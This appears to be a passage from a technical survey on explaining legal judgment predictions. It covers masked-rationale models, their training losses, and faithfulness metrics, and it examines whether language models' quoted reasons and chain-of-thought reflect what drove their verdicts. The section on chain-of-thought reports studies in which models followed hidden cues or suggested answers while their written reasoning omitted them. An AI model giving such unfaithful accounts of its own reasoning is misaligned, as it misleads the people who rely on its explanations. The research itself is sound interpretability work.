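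*Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used a different method, the Gumbel trick, to make training faster and more stable. In the version used by *Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026), the extractor gives each word one score for keeping it and one for hiding it. The program adds random noise to both scores, divides them by a number τ called the temperature, and converts them into two shares that add up to 1. If the score for keeping is ahead by 1 after the noise is added, the word's "keep" share is 0.55 at τ = 5 and 0.99995 at τ = 0.1. The predictor receives this share rounded to 0 or 1, while the gradient calculation uses the unrounded share. Training starts at τ = 5, where the shares respond smoothly to the scores, and ends at τ = 0.1, where rounding hardly changes the shares.

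Chalkidis and colleagues use a simpler version, with no noise or temperature. When their model predicts, it turns each score into a mask value of 1 or 0, using a threshold of 0.5. The gradient calculation skips this step and treats the mask as if it were the score itself. The gradient is therefore approximate, but the method adds almost no computation.

The method of Jain and colleagues avoids joint training. It trains an ordinary classifier on full texts, scores the words, for example by attention weights, and then trains a new predictor on only the highest-scoring words. No gradient has to pass through the mask, but any weakness in the scoring method carries over to the extract.

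### The European Court model

Chalkidis and colleagues used the select-then-predict design for their European Court model, which predicts the articles that applicants invoke. They trained it on 9,000 cases and kept 1,000 for development (choosing settings) and 1,000 for testing. A test case has 25 paragraphs of fact on average, and the model keeps or hides whole paragraphs. It works in six steps:

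1. A small BERT encoder, already trained on legal text, turns each paragraph into a vector without looking at the others.
2. Two more transformer layers update each paragraph's vector using the vectors of the other paragraphs.
3. Two separate layers convert each updated vector into one version for prediction and another for selection.
4. From the selection version, the extractor calculates a score between 0 and 1. The paragraph's mask value, z, is 1 if the score is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise.
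5. The program multiplies each prediction vector by its z and takes the largest value in each position across all paragraphs. This gives one vector for the case.
6. A final layer turns that vector into a separate probability for each of the 40 articles.

The model uses one mask for all 40 articles. Since the average case involves almost two alleged breaches, a reader may get a single list of paragraphs for a case about both ill-treatment and an unfair trial, without being told which paragraphs support which allegation.

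Chalkidis and colleagues tested four extra losses that reward good masks. The **sparsity** loss controls how much text the model keeps:

L_s = | T − (1/N) Σ zᵢ |

N is the number of paragraphs and T is the target share, which they set at 0.3 because the silver rationales contain about 30% of the paragraphs. Without this loss, the model kept 90% of the paragraphs in the development cases.

The **continuity** loss, adapted from the beer-review model, discourages gaps:

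L_c = (1/(N−1)) Σ | zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁ |

In a case with ten paragraphs, the mask 0011100000 switches twice and has a continuity loss of 0.22, while 0100100100 switches six times and has a loss of 0.67. Chalkidis and colleagues doubted that this loss would help, since each paragraph makes sense on its own and the important facts can lie far apart in a chronological account. They measured agreement by R-precision, the percentage of correct paragraphs among the model's k most confident choices, where k is the number of paragraphs in the reference rationale. Against the silver rationales of the development cases, R-precision fell from 39.0 without the continuity loss to 34.1 with a weight of 0.01 and 23.9 with a weight of 0.1, so they dropped the loss from the remaining experiments.

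The **comprehensiveness** loss penalises a mask that leaves useful evidence behind. It compares the mask Z with its complement Zᶜ, which keeps exactly the paragraphs that Z hides. In its original form, which Yu and colleagues proposed in 2019, it is

L_g = max(L_p − L_pᶜ + h, 0)

L_p is the prediction loss with the selected paragraphs, L_pᶜ is the loss with the others, and h is a margin. If L_p is 0.3, L_pᶜ is 0.4 and h is 0.2, the penalty is 0.1. With the same margin, the penalty is zero once L_pᶜ exceeds L_p by at least 0.2.

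This loss deals with the kind of repetition that made occlusion fail in the invented appeal, where two sentences both conveyed that the inquiry was unfair. If the extractor kept only one of them, the other would stay in the complement, the complement would still predict well, and the penalty would remain.

A fixed margin suits a task with two outcomes better than one with 40 articles, because the prediction loss has no upper limit and some articles are much harder to predict than others. Chalkidis and colleagues therefore tried two alternatives. The first compares probabilities. For an article that the applicant invoked, the penalty is ŷᶜ − ŷ + h, where ŷ is the probability from the selected paragraphs, ŷᶜ is the probability from the rest, and h is the margin. For any other article, the signs of ŷ and ŷᶜ are reversed. The loss is the average penalty over all articles. The published formula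 has no cut-off at zero. Without one, h would only add a constant to the loss, so the cut-off in the original version presumably still applies. The second alternative, L_g = |cos(D, Dᶜ)|, needs no margin. It pushes the case vector D, built from the selected paragraphs, away from the vector Dᶜ, built from the rest.

The **singularity** loss is their own invention. A mask can easily beat its complement without being the best one available, for instance if it finds the evidence for two alleged breaches and misses a third. So they also compare it with a random mask Zʳ, drawn afresh for each case in every round of training:

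L_r = γ × L_g(Z, Zʳ), where γ = 1 − cos(Z, Zʳ)

The factor γ reduces the penalty when the two masks overlap. If each keeps three paragraphs and they have one in common, γ is 0.67. If they keep the same three, γ is 0, because a mask cannot outperform an identical one.

The total loss is

L = L_p + λ_s L_s + λ_c L_c + λ_g (L_g + L_pᶜ) + λ_r (L_r + L_pʳ)

L_pᶜ and L_pʳ train the model to predict from the complement and from the random selection too. Without them, better predictions from the selected paragraphs would be weak evidence for the selection, because the model would never have learned to use the other two inputs.

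### What the losses achieved

The table gives the test results, averaged over five training runs. F1 measures prediction accuracy. Every model except the last two includes the sparsity loss. The model trained on silver rationales learns to select the paragraphs that the court cited.

| Training of the mask | F1, all paragraphs | F1, selected only | F1, unselected only | R-precision against the expert (± spread) |
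|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity only | 73.1 | 69.5 | 58.8 | 51.9 ± 5.7 |
| Comprehensiveness, original | 72.8 | 68.1 | 59.0 | 48.9 ± 6.5 |
| Comprehensiveness, case vectors | 72.6 | 69.8 | 59.6 | 50.9 ± 3.2 |
| Singularity, with probabilities | 72.8 | 70.5 | 55.9 | 53.6 ± 2.3 |
| Silver rationales | 73.1 | 69.2 | 56.7 | 51.4 ± 6.7 |
| Random selection | – | – | – | 35.1 ± 1.7 |

Selecting paragraphs lowers accuracy only slightly. The best select-then-predict model scored 70.5 using about 30% of the paragraphs, compared with 73.7 for an otherwise similar model with no mask. On average, the probability that the select-then-predict model gave to the articles the applicants had invoked fell by 0.040 when it used only the selected paragraphs (sufficiency, where lower is better) and by 0.204 when it used only the unselected ones (comprehensiveness, where higher is better).

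Still, the unselected paragraphs gave an F1 of 55.9, compared with 30.8 for random guessing. Either the mask misses much of the evidence or information from the selected paragraphs reaches the predictor some other way. The comprehensiveness loss also did not improve comprehensiveness, measured as the drop in probability. The drop was 0.181 with sparsity alone, and adding the comprehensiveness loss reduced it to 0.171 in the original version and 0.156 in the version with case vectors. Only the singularity loss increased the drop.

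The agreement with the legal expert is well above chance, but it is harder to attribute it to any particular loss. Singularity scores 1.7 points higher than sparsity alone, which is less than the variation between runs. The better argument for singularity may be that it reduced this variation from 5.7 points to 2.3, making a bad model less likely. It also did slightly better than training on silver rationales, though the expert's comparison showed that those are noisy.

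The 50 expert-marked cases are also easier than most. Chalkidis and colleagues restricted them to complaints about the right to life, torture, liberty and fair trial, where the complaint is usually clear from the facts. On all 1,000 test cases, measured against silver rationales, R-precision was 43.3, compared with 30.7 for random selection. Some articles can barely be predicted from the facts, which leaves little prediction to explain. The unmasked model's F1 on the development cases was 85.9 for torture but 29.2 for the right to an effective remedy.

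Some of the errors look like word association. The model selected references to health problems and medical examinations as support for torture complaints, even when there was no concrete evidence of ill-treatment.

### Leaks through the paragraph vectors

The argument for select-then-predict models depends on the predictor having no access to the hidden text. In the European Court model, the predictor has some access, because step 2 mixes information between paragraphs before step 5 applies the mask. The vector of a kept paragraph may therefore carry information from hidden ones. For example, the extract could consist of a paragraph giving the applicant's date of birth, while that paragraph's vector also encodes that police officers beat him.

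Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that all their models probably leak in this way. The leak makes their faithfulness figures hard to interpret. If the vectors of the selected paragraphs contain traces of the other 70%, the drop of only 0.040 makes the selection look more sufficient than it is. A leak from selected paragraphs into unselected ones would help explain why the unselected ones predict so well, and would make the selection look less important than it is. The size of either effect is unknown.

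The remedy is to hide the paragraphs and then encode the remaining ones again. Dai and Goebel do this with words, replacing the hidden ones with zeros before the predictor's transformer layers mix them. This approach requires running an encoder a second time and, in most designs, training a second one.

Chalkidis and colleagues tried two separate encoders, which doubled the model from about 42 to 83 million parameters. Prediction accuracy stayed the same, but overlap with silver rationales was worse, with an F1 of 29 instead of 39. These scores varied by 9 and 5 points between runs, respectively, so the difference is not very reliable. Two encoders would also not stop the leak if the predictor's encoder still mixed information between paragraphs before the mask removed any of them.

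### Private codes

The extractor reads the whole case, so its choice of which words to keep can itself signal the outcome. A predictor that sees only those words can then learn to rely on that signal instead of their meaning.

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give an extreme example from a beer review. The model correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance, but its entire rationale was a full stop. If the extractor happens to keep full stops more often in positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a sign of a positive rating. Keeping them in positive reviews then lowers the extractor's loss, so training reinforces the pattern.

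The same could happen in the invented appeal. Nearly every appeal contains a sentence granting leave to appeal and a sentence of background about the appellant. An extractor could keep the sentence granting leave when the appeal looks likely to succeed and the background sentence when it looks likely to fail. The predictor would then be right most of the time, using sentences that carry no legal weight. The extract would also pass a sufficiency test, since the kept sentence is enough for the prediction. But the extractor would in effect have made the prediction, and the extract would not show how.

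Liu and colleagues showed how little a predictor needs by training an extractor to keep a random 10% of each review, without rewarding it for accuracy, and then training a predictor on these fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews but not on new ones, which suggests that it had mostly memorised quirks of the training texts. A predictor trained on complete reviews got only about 58% on the training fragments, so they contained little real evidence. Such memorisation isn't quite the same as a shared code, but one could start this way, because the extractor gets a low loss during training for passing on useless words.

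Their remedy adds a third network, the attacker, which selects a passage from each text that makes the predictor output the wrong label. For example, if the predictor has learned to treat full stops as positive, the attacker can select one from a negative review. Training then pushes the predictor towards a 50% probability for such passages. On three sets of beer reviews, each tested with three extract lengths, this always improved the overlap with the words that people had marked. The largest gain was for appearance, where F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8.

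Judgments would be harder for this method than beer reviews, because a judgment normally sets out real arguments for both sides. The attacker could select the losing side's best argument, and training would then teach the predictor that it means nothing. Liu and colleagues consider texts with mixed evidence. Suppose a genuine positive reason appears with frequency a in positive texts and b in negative ones. If the extractor always selects it in positive texts and the attacker always selects it in negative ones, the predictor's probability settles at

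(a + 0.5b) / (a + b)

This is at least 0.75 as long as b is no larger than a. So the predictor still favors the right outcome, but when both sides' arguments appear in almost every case, even a good reason might get a probability of only about 0.75.

The comprehensiveness loss also gives some protection against codes. If the extractor keeps only a full stop, the complement contains all the real evidence, so it should predict the outcome well and trigger the penalty. The two-stage method of Jain and colleagues removes the feedback that strengthens a code, because it fixes the selection before training the new predictor. But the model that scores the words has processed the full text, so its selection could still accidentally indicate the outcome.

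### Locking onto an early choice

The extractor learns from the predictor which passages are useful, and the predictor learns only from the passages the extractor selects. At the start of training, neither works well. If the extractor happens to favour paragraphs with hearing dates, the predictor learns to use dates. When the extractor then selects a paragraph about the merits, the predictor does poorly because it has trained on few like it, and the higher loss pushes the extractor back to the dates. Dai and Goebel call this a "chicken and egg" problem and report that earlier researchers described it as "interlocking".

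They found that it hurts small networks most. To reduce the problem, they first train a large select-then-predict model and use it as a teacher. A smaller student model learns from the labels as usual, but its extractor also learns to match the teacher's probability of keeping each word, and its predictor learns to match the teacher's predictions. On film reviews, with 10% of the words selected, the smallest student's accuracy rose from 86.3% to 89.2%, compared with an average of 91.2% for the teachers.

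These figures show that the predictions improved, but they don't measure whether the reasons did. Dai and Goebel judge a rationale by how accurately the model predicts from it. They reject agreement with human annotators as a standard because a faithful extract should expose a bias in the data even if no human would pick that extract. This is a fair point about faithfulness, but Liu and colleagues have an equally good reason to reject accuracy as a measure, which is that a private code also predicts very accurately. A student model could learn such a code from its teacher. Dai and Goebel accept that these codes remain possible and argue that training with a teacher makes the student less free to develop a new one, but this helps only if someone has first checked the teacher.

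A larger pre-trained network does not always select better passages either. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared BERT with a GRU, an older and much smaller type of network, in the same select-then-predict design. For the smell of beers, the overlap with human-marked words was 32.0 with BERT and 41.8 with the GRU. They attribute this to BERT's layers, each of which mixes information between words. By the last layer, the words' vectors are so similar that it is hard for the extractor to distinguish a relevant word from a comma. With BERT, almost half the test reviews had a correct prediction but a rationale that contained at most a fifth of the marked words and was at least 30% punctuation, articles and the like.

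Yuan and colleagues use BERT's earlier layers as the extractor and its later ones as the predictor, removing irrelevant words along the way. During training, they also use the full text to keep the predictor's output reasonable. This raised the overlap by up to 17 points over earlier methods that used such networks.

These three recent remedies were tested on reviews of beers, hotels and films, and on some images and graphs, but not on legal text. A beer review averages 145 words, while a European Court case runs to thousands, so in a court case the extractor has far more irrelevant text that it could keep selecting and far more ways to signal an outcome through its choice of passages.

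### Learning a mask for one case

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, apply similar losses without training an extractor. Their method, MaRC, takes a finished classifier, leaves it unchanged, and learns a new mask for each text. Every word i gets a value λᵢ between 0 and 1, and the method builds two versions of the text:

- x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)b, which keeps the words with high values
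- x̃ᶜ = (1 − λ)x + λb, which keeps the others

Here x stands for the word vectors of the text and b for the vectors of padding tokens, which carry no information. A word with λ = 0.9 is thus 90% itself and 10% padding. The method adjusts the mask step by step to reduce

−log p(c | x̃) + log p(c | x̃ᶜ) + α_λ (average λ)² − α_σ (average log σ)

where c is the label to explain. The first term rewards a high probability for c when the classifier reads the kept words, and the second rewards a low probability when it reads the rest. The third keeps the extract short. The fourth favours connected passages, using a number σ for each word that controls how far the word's influence spreads. The method does not adjust λ directly. It gives each word i a weight wᵢ, and calculates the mask value of word j as

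λⱼ = sigmoid( Σᵢ wᵢ × exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ) )

The sigmoid function maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. A word two places away receives 14% of the weight when σ = 2 and 82% when σ = 20. High values of σ therefore make the mask values of neighbouring words rise and fall together, although the mask can still change sharply where that lowers the total enough.

On film reviews, MaRC matched human-marked words better than occlusion, LIME and several gradient methods, with an F1 of 0.473 compared with 0.436 for the best of the others. It did particularly well at finding whole passages. When Brinner and Zarrieß left out the second term, F1 fell to 0.396 and comprehensiveness fell from 0.518 to 0.304. One would expect this if reviews repeat their reasons, since a short mask can satisfy the first term by including only one statement of a reason.

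The drawback is that MaRC is slow. It needs hundreds of runs for each text, each with a gradient calculation, while a trained extractor produces its selection in the same run as the prediction. Brinner and Zarrieß report two to three minutes per text with a standard BERT. At that rate, 1,000 texts take about 42 hours. For a judgment of eight chunks, 300 steps with two runs per chunk, one for each version of the text, would require 4,800 encoder runs and as many backward calculations. Occlusion would require 161 encoder runs.

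MaRC can explain a classifier already in use without changing its accuracy. It also avoids joint training, in which an extractor and a predictor could develop a code that signals the outcome through the choice of passages. But because the classifier read the whole case, MaRC can't guarantee that the prediction depended only on the extract. A trained extractor offers a stronger guarantee in principle, provided that the predictor receives no information from the rest of the case and the two haven't developed such a code.

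Like occlusion, MaRC also gives its classifier text that is partly padding, which the classifier was not trained on. A search over hundreds of steps may then find an odd mixture of text and padding that produces a high probability. Brinner and Zarrieß know of this risk from work on images, where such searches can find noise that a network classifies with confidence. To limit the risk, they add random noise during the search and rely on the smoothness of the mask.

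Unlike the remedies for trained extractors, MaRC has been tested on legal text, by Namazov and colleagues, who applied it to their classifier of European Court cases. In the original experiments, c was the correct label, which a court using the system would not know, so they used the classifier's prediction instead. This also means that when the prediction is wrong, the mask explains it rather than marking evidence for an outcome the classifier rejected.

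MaRC had the best faithfulness scores of the methods compared, at 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness (higher is better for both). The next best scores were 0.31 and 0.62. Part of this lead comes from MaRC's design, because it searches for masks that do well on almost exactly these measures. But when the classifier read only MaRC's extracts, its F1 was 0.58, compared with 0.77 on full texts, 0.73 on extracts chosen by attention weights and 0.51 on random ones. This low F1 is hard to explain, given how well the extracts preserve the classifier's confidence.

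The smoothness terms were also less effective on judgments than on film reviews. MaRC produced about 29 fragments per case, each around 18 tokens long, and in seven cases out of ten a legal expert found that the fragments neither supported a violation nor were enough to establish one.

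## Asking a large language model to quote the sentences it relied on

The classifiers described so far output only probabilities. A large language model, the type of network behind chatbots, also writes text, so a user can ask for a verdict and the decisive sentences in a single instruction, or prompt. Current models can process most judgments without splitting them into chunks, and prompting them requires no training on decision labels or annotated explanations.

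### Prompting for a verdict and its reasons

Nigam and colleagues used a typical prompt, taken from earlier work on Indian cases. They told the model that 1 means an accepted appeal and 0 a rejected one, and asked it to explain its answer "by predicting important sentences that lead to the decision". They then gave it two solved cases, each with a prediction and an explanation, followed by the new case. Including the solved cases slightly breaches the condition that nobody supplies explanations, but a prompt without them meets it.

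The prompt asks for the prediction before the quotations. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends only on the text before it, so writing the quotations cannot have helped the model reach its prediction. The quoted sentences may have influenced the prediction when the model read the case, but the model chooses which ones to quote after it has written its answer. Asking for the quotations first lets them affect the prediction, though it doesn't ensure that they do.

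Early results were poor. On the PredEx test cases, Google's Gemini Pro got 58% of outcomes right when the prompt asked only for a prediction, and 51% when it asked for an explanation too. A conventional classifier that read the cases in chunks reached 78%. In a bank's appeal over pledged sugar, Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta, predicted that the court would reject the appeal and then argued that the court would uphold the bank's rights. It also cited two paragraphs for statements they do not contain. Both models are long out of date, but newer models' answers should still be checked for these errors.

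### Training on expert explanations

Nigam and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 12,178 PredEx cases, together with the passages that law students had marked. For the sugar case, the tuned model predicted the right outcome and copied two paragraphs of the court's reasoning almost word for word. This is a proper extract, but the model learned what an extract should look like from thousands of annotated explanations, so the method no longer works without them.

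Tuning made the explanations more similar to the students' passages but did not clearly improve them. On PredEx, a score for shared words rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while the average expert rating for 50 cases fell from 3.06 to 2.84 out of 5. For 54 ILDC cases, the published average ratings are 3.65 for the untuned model and 3.30 for the tuned one. These two averages were probably swapped, because the published counts of individual ratings give exactly the reverse.

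*NyayaAnumana and INLegalLlama* (2024) adds a step, training Llama-2-7B further on about 138,000 Indian judgments before tuning it on the PredEx explanations. The resulting model, INLegalLlama, reached 76% accuracy on PredEx and an expert rating of 3.54, while a version that only predicted outcomes reached 52% accuracy. The paper attributes this gap to step-by-step reasoning, but the prompts it borrowed suggest that the model states its decision before its explanation. If so, training on explanations may have improved the model's predictions, but writing an explanation cannot have improved a decision the model had already stated.

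This kind of training also rewards the model for reproducing what students marked as the court's reasoning. The training data don't show what influences the model's own prediction, so the improved explanations are more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

### Vichara

*Vichara* improves the predictions without tuning the language model. It divides the task into six steps:

1. A separately trained classifier labels each sentence by its role, such as fact, argument, precedent or ruling of the present court.
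2. The language model reads the sentences labelled as facts and extracts the parties, the issue and what each side wants.
3. It goes through the judgment in segments and lists the "decision points", recording for each the issue, who decided it, the outcome and any reasons.
4. It summarises the present court's ruling from that court's decision points and from the last sentence labelled as its ruling.
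5. It compares this summary with what the appellant wanted and outputs 1 or 0.
6. It writes an explanation under five headings, from the facts to the conclusion.

Using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, the system was right in 82% of PredEx cases and 80% of the 56 expert-marked ILDC cases. In steps 4 and 5, it comes closer to reading the ruling than to predicting it. The language model also writes the output in its own words, so the output is not an extractive explanation.

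Three practising advocates rated 25 explanations from each of four language models from 1 to 5. GPT-4o mini averaged 4.57 for clarity (how readable and coherent the explanation is), 4.96 for linking (how well it connects the facts and reasoning to the predicted outcome) and 4.37 for usefulness to a lawyer. None of these ratings measures whether the prediction depended on the reasons given. In step 6 the model receives the predicted outcome and has to justify it, so we should expect a high linking score even when the prediction is wrong, which happens in about a fifth of cases. The advocates had the case documents and may have marked down invented statements, but checking for them was not part of any criterion.

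### Checking a quotation

A quoted sentence can explain a prediction only if it is in the case and the prediction depends on it. A program can check the first condition by searching the case for the exact words, after standardizing spaces and punctuation. It should reject near matches, because a missing "not" reverses the meaning. A simpler solution is to number the sentences and have the model return only numbers. The program then prints the corresponding sentences, so the model cannot alter or invent one. The model can still choose a bad sentence, such as one in which the court merely sets out the losing side's argument.

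Testing the second condition requires an experiment, because a prompt that asks for important sentences tends to produce ones that support the verdict, and only changing the text can show which ones caused it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads part of a text and draws a false conclusion from it, so that part causes the conclusion without supporting it.

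### Deleting sentences and rerunning the model

Occlusion works on a language model much as it does on a classifier, except that the program can delete a sentence instead of replacing it with zeros, so the remaining text still reads more or less normally. But each sentence requires another run on the whole judgment rather than on one chunk, and an average ILDC judgment has about 144 sentences.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the number of runs by adapting the approach of LIME:

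1. For a text of d sentences, the program draws random lists v of d ones and zeros. On average, each list keeps half the sentences.
2. For each list, it deletes the sentences marked 0 and records f(v), the probability that the model now gives to its original answer.
3. It converts this probability into log odds, g(v) = ln[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], which have no upper or lower limit and so suit a linear formula better.
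4. It fits g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, choosing the weights that minimise the squared error plus λ(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The weight wᵢ is the score of sentence i.

The λ term, known as LASSO, sets most of the weights to exactly zero, so the method can use fewer runs than there are sentences. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences. The method assumes that an answer depends on only a few sentences, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true of news summaries and questions about encyclopaedia articles. With 32 runs, their method did at least as well as deleting one sentence at a time, attention and gradients at finding the sentences whose removal made the answer less likely. They did not test it on judgments, where more sentences may matter.

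As with LIME, random deletion helps when a judgment repeats a reason. In the invented appeal, single deletions ranked the sentence on leave to appeal, S6, above the two about the unfair inquiry, S3 and S5. Removing S3 lowers the log odds by 0.18 if S5 is still there and by 1.77 if it is not. Random deletion makes these two situations equally common, so without the λ term the weight of S3 would be their average, 0.97. The same calculation gives S5 a weight of 1.03. S6 gets 0.90, assuming that its effect does not depend on the other sentences, and falls to third place.

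The fit is still wrong about single sentences, since it estimates the effect of removing only S3 as 0.97 instead of 0.18. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) warns that surrogate formulas of this kind can fail when parts of a text interact. It presents an algorithm that estimates the effect of every single deletion to a guaranteed accuracy. The number of runs depends on the desired accuracy, not on the length of the text, which could make occlusion practical for long judgments. The algorithm would still miss repeated reasons, like any method that deletes one sentence at a time.

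When Cohen-Wang and colleagues score one statement in a response, they keep everything the model wrote before it. This can cause a problem with models that reason in writing before they answer. If the reasoning quotes the deleted sentence, the model can still read it there, and the deletion will seem to have no effect on the verdict. The program should therefore make the model write its reasoning again after each deletion. This takes longer and adds random variation, since the reasoning may differ between runs on the same case.

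### When the provider hides the probabilities

Some commercial services return the probabilities of the tokens that the model wrote, but no other internal figures. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) reports experiments under this restriction. The restriction hardly matters for a verdict of 1 or 0, because if the model writes 0 instead of 1, the probability of 1 is roughly one minus the probability of 0.

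If a service returns only text, the user can estimate the probability of a verdict by running the same prompt many times and counting the verdicts. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) estimates hidden probabilities this way to detect which model wrote a text. Small effects take many runs to measure. Hiding S5 in the invented appeal lowered the probability of acceptance from 0.80 to 0.76, and for this difference to be twice its standard error, the user needs about 860 runs with the sentence and 860 without it. Counting is therefore practical for finding a sentence that reverses the verdict, or for testing a whole set of quotations together, but not for ranking 144 sentences by small effects.

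In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) adapt sufficiency and comprehensiveness to services that return only text. They test whether the text the model writes from the shortened input still implies the original statement. They also train a small network to predict which input sentences mattered, so that explaining a new answer needs no further runs of the language model. But that network learns from input-output pairs which sentences belong together, and a sentence may fit a verdict well without having influenced it.

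### Swapping the legal authority

Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, tested whether a model's verdict depends on the law it cites. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted each model to reason step by step, name the authority it relied on and end with a verdict. They then replaced the authority with an unrelated one, kept the facts the same and checked whether the verdict changed. For example, they asked whether the same facts showed a breach of Article 8 of the European Convention, on private life, and of Article 3, on torture.

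"Authority" is a loose term here. In the Supreme Court benchmark it is only an area of law, and in the contract benchmark it is an obligation that a confidentiality agreement may or may not contain. Most models were tested on 30 cases per benchmark. The last column covers cases where the correct answers for the two authorities differ, so a model that made no errors would always change its verdict.

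| Benchmark | The model decides | Verdict changed | Changed where correct answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Whether the state breached a given article | 31.0–58.6% | 21.4–53.3% |
| US Supreme Court | Whether the case belongs to a given area of law | 30.0–76.7% | 33.3–66.7% |
| CaseHOLD (US precedents) | Which of five holdings fits the excerpt | 0.0–21.7% | – |
| ContractNLI | Whether the agreement contains a given obligation | 43.3–50.0% | 50.0–66.7% |

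The models named the right authority in 66.7% to 100% of their answers, usually by repeating it in the opening sentence. Naming it is therefore very weak evidence that the verdict depended on it. On the Supreme Court cases, for example, the largest model changed its verdict more often than any other model (76.7%). Once its internal signals had settled on an answer, however, it named the area of law again in only 10% of cases.

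The third column of the table is hard to interpret because a state may have breached both articles or neither, in which case the verdict should stay the same. The last column avoids this problem, but ordinary mistakes still affect it. A model that answers 83% of questions correctly, with independent errors, should change its verdict in about 72% of the last column's cases. Qwen3-14B had this accuracy on the European cases but changed its verdict in only 52%. The shortfall suggests that the model bases some verdicts on the facts regardless of which article the question mentions, though with 30 cases the estimate is rough.

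CaseHOLD provides weaker evidence. Sadhu and colleagues changed only the name of the cited precedent, to "Doe v. Roe". A lawyer who could work out the holding from the surrounding text would also give the same answer, so a low rate of changed answers shows that the name was often unnecessary to the prediction, not that the reasoning was bad.

Some of the changes may also be unrelated to the law, because just rewording the question about Article 8 reversed 14% to 23% of verdicts.

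Another recent experiment changed the facts and kept the law the same. *JPO* (2026) presents a method for training models to predict criminal judgments. To test it, legal collaborators edited one decisive fact in each of 500 cases, such as the quantity of drugs or the severity of an injury, and checked whether the predicted article, charge or sentence changed in the direction the law requires. It did in 43% of cases for the original language model, 61% after ordinary fine-tuning and 83% after JPO training. This is good evidence that the trained model's predictions depend on legally relevant facts, but it doesn't show whether the model's explanations mention those facts.

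In the same paper, JPO's training explanations come from a "teacher" model that is given both the case and the judgment. The researchers changed the teacher's prompt because, in early experiments, it reasoned backwards from the outcome.

### Whether a model's own explanation is informative

Sadhu and colleagues' result agrees with earlier evidence on chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this evidence. In one experiment, researchers arranged multiple-choice questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. Models often followed the pattern, but their reasoning never mentioned it. In another, researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. When the suggestion changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1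 about 39%. The paper also cites a warning that such tests can overstate the problem.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reach a more favourable result with a different test. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. They collected answers and explanations from 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of similar questions. Other language models acted as observers and predicted the answer to the second question in each pair, with and without the explanation of the first. The measure is

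gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, the gain is 4 points out of a possible 20, or 20%. The models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. They also helped more than explanations that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about its decisions that other models' explanations lack. But 5% to 15% of explanations were so misleading that every observer made the wrong prediction.

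These findings are compatible with those of Sadhu and colleagues. An explanation can be informative on average even if one part of it, the name of the authority, is almost uninformative because the model includes it every time. Even a gain of 37% leaves most of the observers' errors uncorrected. Mayne and colleagues also used very different material. Their profiles were short, listing details such as a patient's age, sex and test results, and the two questions in a pair differed in at most two features. When there are about ten features to choose from, it helps a great deal to learn which ones mattered. A judgment has many more possible reasons, and a model can quote several good ones without including the one that influenced its prediction.

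It is also uncertain whether a model can identify the sentences it relied on. Rezaee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B write short biographies from lists of facts, then asked it which facts lay behind each sentence. Its answers agreed more with the guesses of another model, Gemma, than with a test that measured the effect of deleting facts. Its first choice was among Gemma's top choices 81% of the time, but among the deletion test's top choices only 43% of the time. The deletion test was probably more accurate, since its first choice nearly always matched the fact whose wording appeared in the sentence. Llama-3.1-8B is a small model, and stronger ones may do better.

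## Testing an explanation when nobody has marked the right sentences

When nobody has marked the right sentences, researchers can check an extract only against the model whose prediction it explains. They usually run the model on the extract alone and on the case without the extract, then compare both results with the original prediction. This tests whether the model relied on the extract (faithfulness), not whether a reader would find the extract convincing (plausibility). A sentence granting leave to appeal should score well if the model relied on it, even if a lawyer would not accept it as a reason for the decision.

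### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

Let p(full) be the probability that the model gives to its predicted outcome when it reads the whole text. For the same outcome, p(extract) is the probability on the extract alone and p(rest) the probability on the text without the extract. DeYoung and colleagues define the two measures as

sufficiency = p(full) − p(extract)

comprehensiveness = p(full) − p(rest)

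A good extract has low sufficiency, because the model needs little else, and high comprehensiveness, because the model does badly without it. It is confusing that a sufficient extract has a low sufficiency, so Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, reversed that measure. In their version, higher is better for both:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, p(full) − p(extract))

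comprehensiveness = max(0, p(full) − p(rest))

Later papers differ in which convention they use, so a sufficiency of 0.040 is good for the European Court paragraph model, while 0.61 is good for MaRC in the experiment by Namazov and colleagues.

The versions also differ when the extract makes the model more confident. If the probability rises from 0.80 on the full text to 0.90 on the extract, DeYoung's sufficiency is −0.10, which is better than the 0 it gives for no change. Carton's is 1, the same as for no change. Confidence may well rise often with judgments, because an extract that omits the losing side's arguments removes reasons for doubt, and neither version penalises an extract for being one-sided.

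Carton and colleagues also normalise both measures by comparing them with the model's output on an empty text, p(empty). When no value needs to be cut off at 0 or 1, their formulas simplify to

normalised sufficiency = 1 − (p(full) − p(extract)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

normalised comprehensiveness = (p(full) − p(rest)) / (p(full) − p(empty))

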